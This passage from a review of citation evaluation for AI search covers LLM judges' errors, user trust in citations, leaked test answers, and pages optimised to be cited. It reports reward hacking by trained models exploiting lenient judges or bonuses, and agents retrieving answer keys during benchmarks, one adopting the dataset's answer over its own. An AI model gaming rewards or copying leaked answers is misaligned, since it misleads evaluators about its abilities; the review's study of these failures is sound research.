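| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Imaginary judge that passes everything | 0.885 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |

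A judge's F1 combines the share of its passes that were right with the share of good citations that it passed. Kappa measures the judge's agreement with the final verdicts beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last row shows why both are useful. A judge that passed every page unread would get a better F1 on relevance than six of the eight real judges, because most of the pages were relevant.

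All eight judges were too strict on relevance, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest and rejected nearly half of the relevant pages. The instructions may be part of the reason, because judges had to decide whether the page provides supporting information for the claim, which blurs relevance with support.

The differences between the judges on support could all be noise. Price did not predict performance, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) similarly found that a local model with 3 billion parameters separated supported from unsupported scientific claims about as well as GPT-4o. But when five validated verifiers scored the same answers, the highest rate of unsupported citations they reported was three to six times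 the lowest. A support rate therefore means little unless the evaluator names the judge.

The ranking of the judges is also fragile. GPT-5-mini led on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, but both were among the six models that helped set the correct verdicts. On the disputed cases, which a person settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance. On support, Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.780.

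A judge can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice out-of-date documents, and it scores the reasons they give because a judge can easily flag a problem for the wrong reason. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, warns that lawyers who accept a model's rationale at face value may not notice when a cited case is real but doesn't support the argument.

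### Lenient and strict judges as rewards

Two judges with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. The error rates that Leung and colleagues published for support imply roughly these counts:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported citations passed | 94 | 61 |
| Supported citations rejected | 21 | 54 |
| Unsupported citations passed | 71 | 12 |
| Unsupported citations rejected | 438 | 497 |

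GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict 89% of the time, yet it rejected 47% of the supported citations. Its accuracy was high because most of the citations were unsupported and it rejected nearly all of those. GPT-5.4-mini was better at recognising supported citations, but 43% of the ones it accepted were unsupported.

Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem on support is rejecting good citations, since they caught at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors. But GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each passed more citations than deserved to pass, so they must have wrongly accepted more than they wrongly rejected.

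They did not train a model with any of these judges, but they expect a lenient one to reward bad citations and a strict one to make a model hedge or cite less. A reward of +1 for a citation that passes and −2 for one that fails, the weights Goyal used, illustrates the second effect. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a supported citation would score 0.53 − 2 × 0.47 = −0.41 on average, so a model would do better to leave out even its good citations unless omitting them was also penalized. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same citation would score about +0.45.

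A lenient judge does the most harm when its mistakes follow a pattern. If GPT-5.4-mini's errors were random, a supported citation would pass 82% of the time and an unsupported one 14%, so training would still favour good sourcing. But if the judge reliably accepted, say, any page that mentioned the right drug, a model could learn to cite such pages.

### Gains that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that judges' mistakes follow patterns and that training produces more of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) set the reward by scoring each answer against a rubric for that question. Three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6,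 then scored the same answers against the same rubrics.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the three-model panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly passed and calculated what share, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
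|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new gains were ones that no panel member accepted. The panel can be wrong too, but results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were similar. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving.

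The study concerned the content of answers, but two of the most common mistakes would matter just as much for citations. In 32.9% of the 53,447 wrongly passed criteria, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. A citation judge would make this mistake if it passed the claim that the council approved a £2 million repair in March when the cited page confirmed only the month. In another 21.1%, the judge checked only that the answer was on the right topic. A citation judge that did this would accept a page as support just because it was on topic. The stronger judge made about one seventh as many mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. So replacing a weak judge with a stronger one should reduce these mistakes without changing which kinds a model can exploit.

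A better judge also can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, it rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness and 0.85 points lower for factual correctness.

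Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is how the criteria are weighted. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. "Cites a clinical guideline" would be a criterion of the first kind, and "misstates none of its sources" one of the second. They didn't retrain the model with different weights, so the explanation is untested. Citation rewards should give substantial weight to errors, since a model can meet the guideline criterion by adding a link.

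A developer can catch some of this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes varying the grading criteria as training goes on, grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's score keeps rising but the stronger judge's does not, that is a sign to stop training.

### What users vote for

Human voters may be no harder to fool than an automated judge that receives the text of the page, because most of them have less time to check it. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on a site where users asked a question and saw answers from two unnamed models with web search. The 13 models they compared are all now old.

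The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to see what the winning answers had in common. The model estimates each answer's chance of winning from the differences between the two answers, and a coefficient of zero means a feature made no difference. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so in an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage on the study's standardised scale raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Longer answers also did better, with a coefficient of 0.334. They have more room for citations, so length may explain part of the citation result.

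An automated pipeline then read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and classified each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for those labelled irrelevant, though some of the latter were on related subjects or came with claims that went slightly beyond the source. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. Users therefore seem to have rewarded citations labelled irrelevant almost as much as supporting ones, but this is a correlation, and the answers may have differed in ways the study did not measure.

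LLM judges that see only the answer cannot tell the two apart. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined four such judges on questions about research. Answers with more diverse citations had win rates 5.2 to 7.5 points higher, a stronger preference than people showed. Results for the number of citations were mixed, so Naboulsi's artificial grader, which mostly rewarded the count, is not a good model of every real judge.

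### Random and broken links

Experiments can show whether the citations themselves change how much people trust an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people in March 2024 for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The site randomly gave them zero, one or five citations per answer. These were either search results for the answer or random links taken from other participants' questions.

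Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance. This seems to conflict with the Search Arena votes, but each participant here saw the same number of citations throughout, while Search Arena users could compare two answers side by side.

After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and replacing them with random ones lowered it by 0.27. Random links left trust only about 0.13 points higher than no links. The paper's abstract presents this as a significant increase, but the published analysis doesn't test that comparison, and the ratings varied so much that a gap of 0.13 could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of its results look more certain than they are.

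Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger, pre-registered experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. References had small effects, raising trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. If references had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing, according to simulations that randomly reassigned people to groups.

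Bad references lowered trust by 0.02 compared with good ones, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are broken or invented. But each answer with bad references had only one faulty link, so someone who clicked on another would have found a working source. For broken links, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large drop in trust. For links to irrelevant pages, which Li and Aral used in only two of the questions, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.14 to +0.12, so it could be as large as the benefit of having references at all.

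### Whether people check

People can notice a bad link only if they look at it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its address, in 9.8% of the answers that had one. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so checking may not have lowered their trust. Participants' trust in the next few answers didn't fall after they had looked at a random link.

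People check sources even less often outside experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of the first three sources it cited. Many people may just have wanted a quick answer, but with so few clicks, a dead or useless link would have done little to lower their opinion of Google.

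No study from 2026 appears to have repeated either trust experiment. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) is the closest. In that study, 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each system's references, and their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references.

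Checking sources seems to help users. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Participants who verified the sources became better at telling when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it too much.

### Is the number of citations a fair signal?

Someone who can't open every link may reasonably take a long list of sources as a sign of a thorough search. That inference works as long as well-sourced answers tend to have more citations than badly sourced ones. Suppose half of all answers are well sourced, and 80% of those have at least five citations, compared with 40% of the rest. Seeing at least five citations then raises the chance that an answer is well sourced from 50% to 67%. If padding raises the share of badly sourced answers with at least five citations to 80% as well, the chance falls back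 to 50%. The count is therefore a useful signal only while citations are hard to add without finding more evidence, or while nobody gains by adding them.

Some data support treating a high citation count as a good sign. In Search Arena, one of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its contests with more search results and 57.6% with fewer, and models with more results also cited more sources. Du and colleagues likewise found that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had far more supported citations per task than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search, despite its lower citation accuracy. A high count can thus indicate more evidence in total without making any particular link more reliable.

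Reasoning models in Search Arena, however, generally won more often than similar models without reasoning, even though they cited fewer sources. Miroyan and colleagues saw the reasoning models discard irrelevant search results, so their shorter citation lists could reflect more work in selecting sources.

The near-equal coefficients for supported and irrelevant citations don't show whether the citation count misleads users, because sensible users who relied on the count without opening links would produce the same result. To find out, researchers would need an independent rating of each answer's quality, which the votes don't provide.

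Even a fair signal can become a bad reward in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a superficial feature, such as certain words or self-praise, to an otherwise ordinary reward. The small model they trained learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It generally learned this sooner when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones early in training (from step 68 in one case) than when it was rarer in good answers (as late as step 478). Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

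They didn't test citations, but a model can add links about as easily as it can praise itself, and good answers often contain many links. If the same pattern holds, a bonus for the number of links would be one of the first things a model learned to exploit. A developer who trains on user votes can reduce this risk by estimating, as Miroyan and colleagues did, how much the citation count contributed to each win, and then leaving that contribution out of the reward.

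## Leaked test answers and pages written to be cited

A cited page can load, be on the right subject, support the claim and have shaped the answer, yet still be poor evidence. It may be a copy of the test, with the correct answer next to the question, or someone may have written it so that AI systems would cite it. A check that only compares the answer with the page misses both problems.

### Test answers on the web

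Researchers often publish their test questions and answers so that others can reproduce the results. An agent that takes the test with web search may then find the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. The name distinguishes it from the older problem of test questions ending up in training data.

Three Perplexity agents were tested in May and June 2025 to see how often they retrieved pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, whose address contained the name of the test. They did so for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, about 1% in SimpleQA, and 2–4% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the dataset and chose the dataset's answer.

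When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak raised the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point. Other sites also carry copies of test questions, so the full effect of leaks was probably larger. The effect also depends on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page at the time.

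In 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that take persistent browsing to locate. The correction came after an improved detection system flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic made a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the versions that used several agents at once, Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran the flagged questions.

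| Model, several agents | Answers flagged | Still correct after blocking | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Together, the models got 13 of the 22 questions right without the leaks. For the single-agent versions, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong, three for Opus and nine for Sonnet, which lowered their scores by 0.24 and 0.71 points. This probably lowered the scores too much, since the models might have solved some of those questions without the leaks.

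### Finding a leak and gaining from it

Older tests have leaked more widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports the results of searching for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. For 13.8% of them, the search snippets contained much of the question and the exact answer.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on six medical tests. They distinguished search results that only point to a dataset or exam site from pages the agent opened that give the question and its answer. These shares come from their counts.

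| Test | Questions | Search results pointed to a dataset or exam site | Agent opened a page with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% |

Suspicious web addresses are therefore a poor measure of leaked answers. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of questions right when it had opened a page with the answer, and about 85% otherwise. Leaving out the leaked questions would lower its score from 87.3% to about 85%.

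The paper's headline claim that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% is less well supported. The 4% appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score on Humanity's Last Exam, 24.8%, and its score on questions with no suspicious search results, 20.8%. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have got all three wrong otherwise, they added only 2 points. The rest of the gap may exist because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty, or because the detector missed some leaks.

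A high leak rate can also come with almost no gain in score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. To measure how much leaks inflate a score, an evaluator has to rerun the same questions with the leaks removed, as Han and colleagues and Anthropic did.

### Where research ends

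A published fix is usually welcome when someone asks an agent to repair a program, but searching for one defeats the purpose of a test of programming ability. The Terminal-Bench team, which tests agents on command-line tasks, treats finding a solution online as reward hacking and scores the attempt as zero. Its *leaderboard integrity update* distinguishes this from cheating, in which the people who submit an agent alter the test or give the agent task-specific information. An LLM judge reviews every passing attempt, and submitters can challenge its verdict.

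Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, applies a similar rule to FrontierCode 2.0, in which agents change real open-source software. An attempt scores zero if a scan of the agent's steps flags it for looking up the solution. The US standards agency NIST looked for the same behaviour in Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using an answer or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 did.

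Instructions can settle some of the doubtful cases in advance. Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves the internet open but tells agents not to look for solutions or hints for the specific task, an approach its developers call "surprisingly effective". Under this rule, an agent may read a software manual but not search for the task's title.

For factual questions, it helps to ask whether the evidence exists independently of the test. Han and colleagues count as leaks only clues that derive from the test itself, such as a copy of the answer key. Wang and colleagues also count the article a question is based on. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, they report a 78% leak rate for Valyu, an agent that appears to search restricted sources such as PubMed. Their definition seems too strict for a test of research, because a doctor with one of these questions would look for the same paper.

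An answer that cites an answer key gets full marks for citation precision, because the key supports the claim word for word. But the reader learns only that the test's author considered the answer correct, and would need the original paper to examine the evidence.

### What optimisation achieves

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing a web page so that AI systems are more likely to cite it or use more of it. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to rank a page high in a list of results. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) surveys 45 studies published up to July 2026.

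The best-known claim is that optimisation raises a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. In the experiment behind it, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each question and changed one of them. They measured each page's share of the answer, giving more weight to text near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the changed page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Adding references raised it to 24.6%, while repeating keywords lowered it to 17.7%.

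These figures don't measure whether the page would have been among the five results at all. The shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if others lose. When pages added references, the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1% and the first-ranked page lost 30.3%. The experiment also did not strictly require added statistics and references to be true, so pages, like answers, can be padded with them to look well sourced.

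Martinez concludes that changing a page the system has already retrieved can affect how the system cites or uses it. None of the 45 studies shows a lasting, cross-platform effect on whether systems find a page or on what readers do next. Some changes that attract citations make a page harder to retrieve.

Much optimisation is harmless or useful. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, compared 949 uncited pages with cited ones retrieved for the same questions. In 65.5% of cases the uncited page lacked information the question called for, and in 23.6% it had technical faults, such as text the system could not read. Their automated tool raised citation rates by a relative 15–40% while changing about 5% of a page. Readers also benefit when a site repairs a page or adds a missing fact. Martinez suggests judging optimisation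 by whether the changes are truthful, preserve the meaning, are disclosed and contain no hidden instructions to the AI system.

### How GEO-Flag detects optimised pages

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a detector for pages written to be cited. Existing detectors often confused optimisation with AI writing. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, did well overall, but the rate at which it wrongly flagged ordinary pages was 77 percentage points higher for AI-written pages than for human-written ones.

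Chu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model on pairs of original and revised pages. The model learned to give the revised page a clearly higher score if it had been optimised, and the same score if an AI system had only improved the grammar and phrasing. The detector's F1 rose from 0.862 to 0.944.

They then took 1,000 real search queries and the pages that Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned for those queries. In late July 2026, they could read 10,095 of the 13,985 pages.

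| Pages | Read | Flagged as optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search results | 5,421 | 8.14% |
| Linked as sources by Gemini | 6,590 | 9.09% |
| All, counting shared pages once | 10,095 | 8.90% |

The detector flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages, 4% of 434 YouTube pages and 20% of 54 Amazon pages. Among pages that gave a last-modified date, the share flagged rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

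AI writing may still account for part of both the total and the rise. The published test results imply that the improved detector wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary AI-written pages and about 1% of human-written ones. If a third of the pages in a sample were AI-written and none had been optimised, it would still flag about 4%. A second test found only three false alarms among 281 ordinary pages, but those pages all dated from before October 2022, when few people used AI to write web pages. Only a fifth of the pages in the main study had a usable date, so the yearly figures come from a small and perhaps unusual group. Chu and colleagues call their results estimates because nobody knows which live pages were optimised.

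### How it grades the sources behind a page

The system also grades the links on each flagged page to see what the page relies on. A language model sorts each link into one of three tiers. The top tier is for primary or strongly accountable authorities, the middle for accountable secondary sources, and the lowest for sources with little editorial control, such as user-contributed content. A program then tests whether the linked page is accessible, and fixed rules combine the tier and the test result into a grade of high, medium or low verifiability.

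Of the 6,663 links on flagged pages, 69.3% got a low grade. The share was 74.2% for flagged pages that Gemini had cited and 45.9% for those from Google Search. Nearly all the low grades went to links in the lowest tier, where every source gets one. Only 33 links from higher tiers got a low grade because their pages could not be found or opened. The model assigned the tier from the web address alone, and its final grades matched the human-based ones 83% of the time.

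Chu and colleagues did not grade the links on unflagged pages, so the figures don't show that optimised pages have worse sources than other pages. The grade also doesn't measure whether the linked page is true or supports the claim. A local historian's blog with a photograph of the Harrow Bridge's opening plaque would get a low grade, although it might be the best evidence of when the bridge opened.

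### Why support checks pass these pages

Suppose a paint manufacturer publishes a page stating that its coating halved the cost of maintaining the Harrow Bridge. The page includes a precise figure and a quotation from the company's own engineer. The company repeats the claim on a second website it owns, with a link to the first. An AI system reads both pages, repeats the claim and cites them.

Both links load, and both pages are on the subject and support the claim, so citation precision and recall are 100%. The system would also pass a perturbation test if it relied on these pages. A judge that correctly applies Rashkin and colleagues' standard has to accept the citations even if the claim is false.

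AI search can cite false claims even when nobody intends to deceive. Search Engine Journal describes an AI-generated falsehood that appeared on a blog and that AI search then presented as cited fact. A partial remedy is to require the answer to say who makes the claim. For example, "The manufacturer says its coating halved the cost" is true as stated, and lets the reader see that the source has an interest.

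### Remedies and their cost in realism

| Remedy | Against leaked answers | Against pages written to be cited | What the test loses in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Stops known copies | Stops known sites | Useful pages on blocked sites |
| Frozen copy of the web | Strong if the copy is clean | Strong if the copy is clean | Recent events and a changing web |
| Private or new questions | Strong until the questions leak | None | Little, if the questions resemble real ones |
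| Source grading | Weak | Partial | Good evidence from obscure publishers |
| Independent corroboration | Weak | Good if the sources are truly independent | True claims that have only one source |

Blocklists need constant work. Dataset owners often insert a marker string so others can find and exclude copies, but Han and colleagues found copies on Hugging Face with the marker removed. Blocking everything published after the test is also unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested date filters on questions that required a model to forecast past events as though they had not happened yet. Despite the filters, a later page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

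*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection. *CAFE* (2026) explains that live search reflects real browsing conditions but makes controlled comparisons difficult. The collection has 100,195 documents for 830 questions, including pages that people have confirmed contain the evidence and misleading pages that don't. Every system searches the same text, and an evaluator can check each citation against the exact text the system read. But the collection's builders made sure it contains the evidence, and nobody does that for a real user searching the web. *CORE* (2026) also uses a version with 553 million documents from a collection made for other purposes. That version is closer to the real web, but its size makes it harder to clear of leaked answers and optimised pages.

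Models can score much lower on new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that models score about 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, although people find the two about equally hard. The article says scores drop because models can no longer answer from memory, but new questions also remove old leaks, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The questions soon become old, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

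Keeping test questions private keeps them useful for longer, but outsiders can't check them for errors. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its index "to prevent gaming". A private test can still reward citations for their appearance. One of the tests in the index, AA-Briefcase, gives agents a set of business files and no internet access. The judges that apply its pass-or-fail criteria don't see those files, and their instructions are to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", not whether the sources support the claims.

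Neither private questions nor a support check would catch the paint manufacturer. Source grading might, if it accounted for who owns the websites as well as how reputable they seem. Evaluators can combine it with a score for whether a source suits the claim. Asking for independent corroboration would work better here, because the second website adds nothing once the common owner is known. The council's maintenance accounts would be a much better second source, but many true claims have no such record online.

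## Scores that combine several checks

No single check catches dead links, off-topic pages, unsupported claims and unsuitable sources, so evaluators often combine several checks into one score. They can average the results or count a claim only if it passes every check, which is called gating.

### Averaging and gating

In the four-claim Harrow Bridge answer, link validity is 1, relevance is 0.67 and precision is 0.33, so their average is 0.67. But only one of the four claims passes every check, so the gated score is 0.25. Part of the gap comes from the uncited claim about repainting, which counts as a failure in the gated score but doesn't enter any of the three ratios. Gating the three citations instead of the four claims gives 0.33.

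An answer can earn the same average when none of its sources support it. If it cited three working pages about the bridge but none contained the facts, link validity and relevance would both be 1 and precision would be 0. The average would still be 0.67, but the gated score would be 0.

A page that supports a claim must also load and be on the right subject, so gating on these three checks (requiring a claim to pass all of them) gives the same result as checking support alone. Gating adds more when the checks can fail separately, such as whether the answer is right and whether the source is suitable. If three such checks each pass 90% of claims, the average is 90%, but the gated score could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the checks fail on the same claims.

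### Right answers with wrong citations

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average about 41 pages each. A model had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure it relied on. To identify the essential passages, the researchers hid them one at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer.

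Their strict score for each question is 1 or 0. To get a 1, the answer must score at least 4 out of 5 from an LLM judge, and the citations must pass either of two tests:

- The judge gives them at least 4 out of 5 for how well they support the answer.
- The boxes match at least 60% of the essential passages. A box matches if the area it shares with the passage is at least half of the area the two cover together.

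One question asked for the hourly rates of two staff roles if a contract ran for five extra years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but scored zero because it marked the wrong price table, which listed $145 where the right one listed $170.

| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Essential pages cited | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8% | 65.4% |
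| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 17.5% |

The answer score is an average mark rather than the share of right answers, so subtracting the strict score from it doesn't give the share of answers that were right but badly cited. For Qwen3.6-Plus, though, the gap is wide enough to show that this share was large. If the judge gave whole-number marks, an average of 85.9 means that at least 64% of the answers scored 4 or 5. Only 17.5% passed the strict test, so more than 40% must have been right but badly cited.

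In the researchers' breakdown by model, imprecisely drawn boxes accounted for only 1–5% of failures, while citations to the wrong page or passage accounted for 35–52%. In the rest, the answer itself was wrong.

When the researchers halved the number of pixels in the page images, Qwen3-VL-235B's strict score fell from 22.5% to 11.8%, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Several of the proprietary models received sharper images than the open models, which may explain part of their lead.

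The strict score also allows padding. The matching test doesn't penalize extra boxes, so a model could pass it by marking most of the passages in a short document. The limit on answer length would make this harder in a long document.

The percentages in CiteVQA don't carry over to the open web, because the models received the documents with the question. They did not have to search and could not cite a dead link or an unsuitable site. The rule that a right answer with a wrong citation scores zero can still be used on the web, but a judge has to check the citations there, because nobody can mark in advance every passage that would support an answer. The results also suggest that citing a whole web page can hide mistakes, since GPT-5.4 cited 83.4% of the essential pages but matched only 31.0% of the essential passages.

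### Failures that one check misses

The checks are less closely related in CITETRACE, the dataset behind *Verified Misguidance* (May 2026). In March and April 2026, Seo and colleagues tested ten models from five companies on 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. GPT-4o mini helped score 761,495 citations from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, with a score of 1 or 2 counting as a failure.

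- Fidelity is whether the answer's text reflects the cited page. 30.6% of citations failed.
- Suitability is whether that type of source suits the subject. A forum scores 5 for programming and 1 for medicine. 27.1% failed.
- Alignment is whether the page's purpose suits the question. A sales page cited for a factual question fails. 5.1% failed.

The fidelity figure combines the 24.5% of citations whose page did not support the claim at all with the 6.1% whose page had only loosely related material. It leaves out the 1.1% whose claim contradicted the page and the 7.1% whose claim overstated it, for example by dropping an important qualification, because they score a 3 or a 4 on the scale. A stricter definition of support that counted these as failures would put the failure rate at 38.8%.

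On average, a citation passed 79% of the checks, but the published shares imply that about 47% of citations passed all three. About 83% of the citations that failed did so on only one check. An evaluator who checked only fidelity would therefore have missed more than 40% of the failed citations.

The models also had different weaknesses. The last column averages the two failure rates.

| Model | Distorted the source | Unsuitable source | Average |
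|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 21.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 31.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 33.6% |

GPT-5 and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro have nearly the same average but opposite strengths. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies and 5.3% from blogs and social media, while Claude Haiku 4.5's shares were 12.8% and 31.8%. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two failure rates is about −0.67. But models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so the sample is closer to five independent data points than ten.

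The low distortion rates of Anthropic's models may be too favourable. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues judged the last two sentences before each citation, which can include text unrelated to the source. For Anthropic, they name a data field that holds an extract from the cited page, according to the company's documentation. If they judged that extract instead of Claude's own sentence, they were partly comparing the page with itself.

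Better reasoning seems to improve fidelity more than the choice of sources. Sonar Reasoning Pro distorted 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary Sonar model, but the two had similar rates of unsuitable sources (31.5% and 30.0%). A gated score may therefore penalise a model for faults in its search engine.

### What the unread pages could change

Seo and colleagues scored 60% of the 1,271,046 citations they collected. Their program could not read the page for 36.8%, and they dropped most of the other unscored citations because the text to be judged was code, a table or a fragment. The program failed on 67.9% of forum addresses and 55.0% of blog and social media addresses, but only 19.6% of news addresses.

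They call their failure rates lower bounds, because forums and blogs are often unsuitable sources. But about a quarter of the lost citations pointed to PDFs and office documents, many of them research papers or official reports. Including those would have lowered the share of unsuitable sources, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 27.1%. The share of all citations passing all three checks would have been about 28% if every unscored citation had failed, and about 68% if every one had passed.

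The losses also affect comparisons between models. PDFs made up 16.8% of GPT-5's citations and 3.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, so the study probably missed more of GPT-5's good sources.

### Evidence across several sources

All of these checks apply to one citation at a time, so three copies of the same press release can pass them all. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with a test that covers the question, the search results, the answer and its citations together. The test has six layers of checks. Scoring stops at the first layer an answer fails, and that layer's number becomes the score. An answer that passes all six layers scores 7.

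They applied the test to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. Every answer had already passed the service's own check for correctness.

| Layer | What the answer must do | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Cite an existing, relevant document for a main claim | 23 (9.0%) |
| 2. Several sources | Cite at least two sources that support the claim | 4 (1.6%) |
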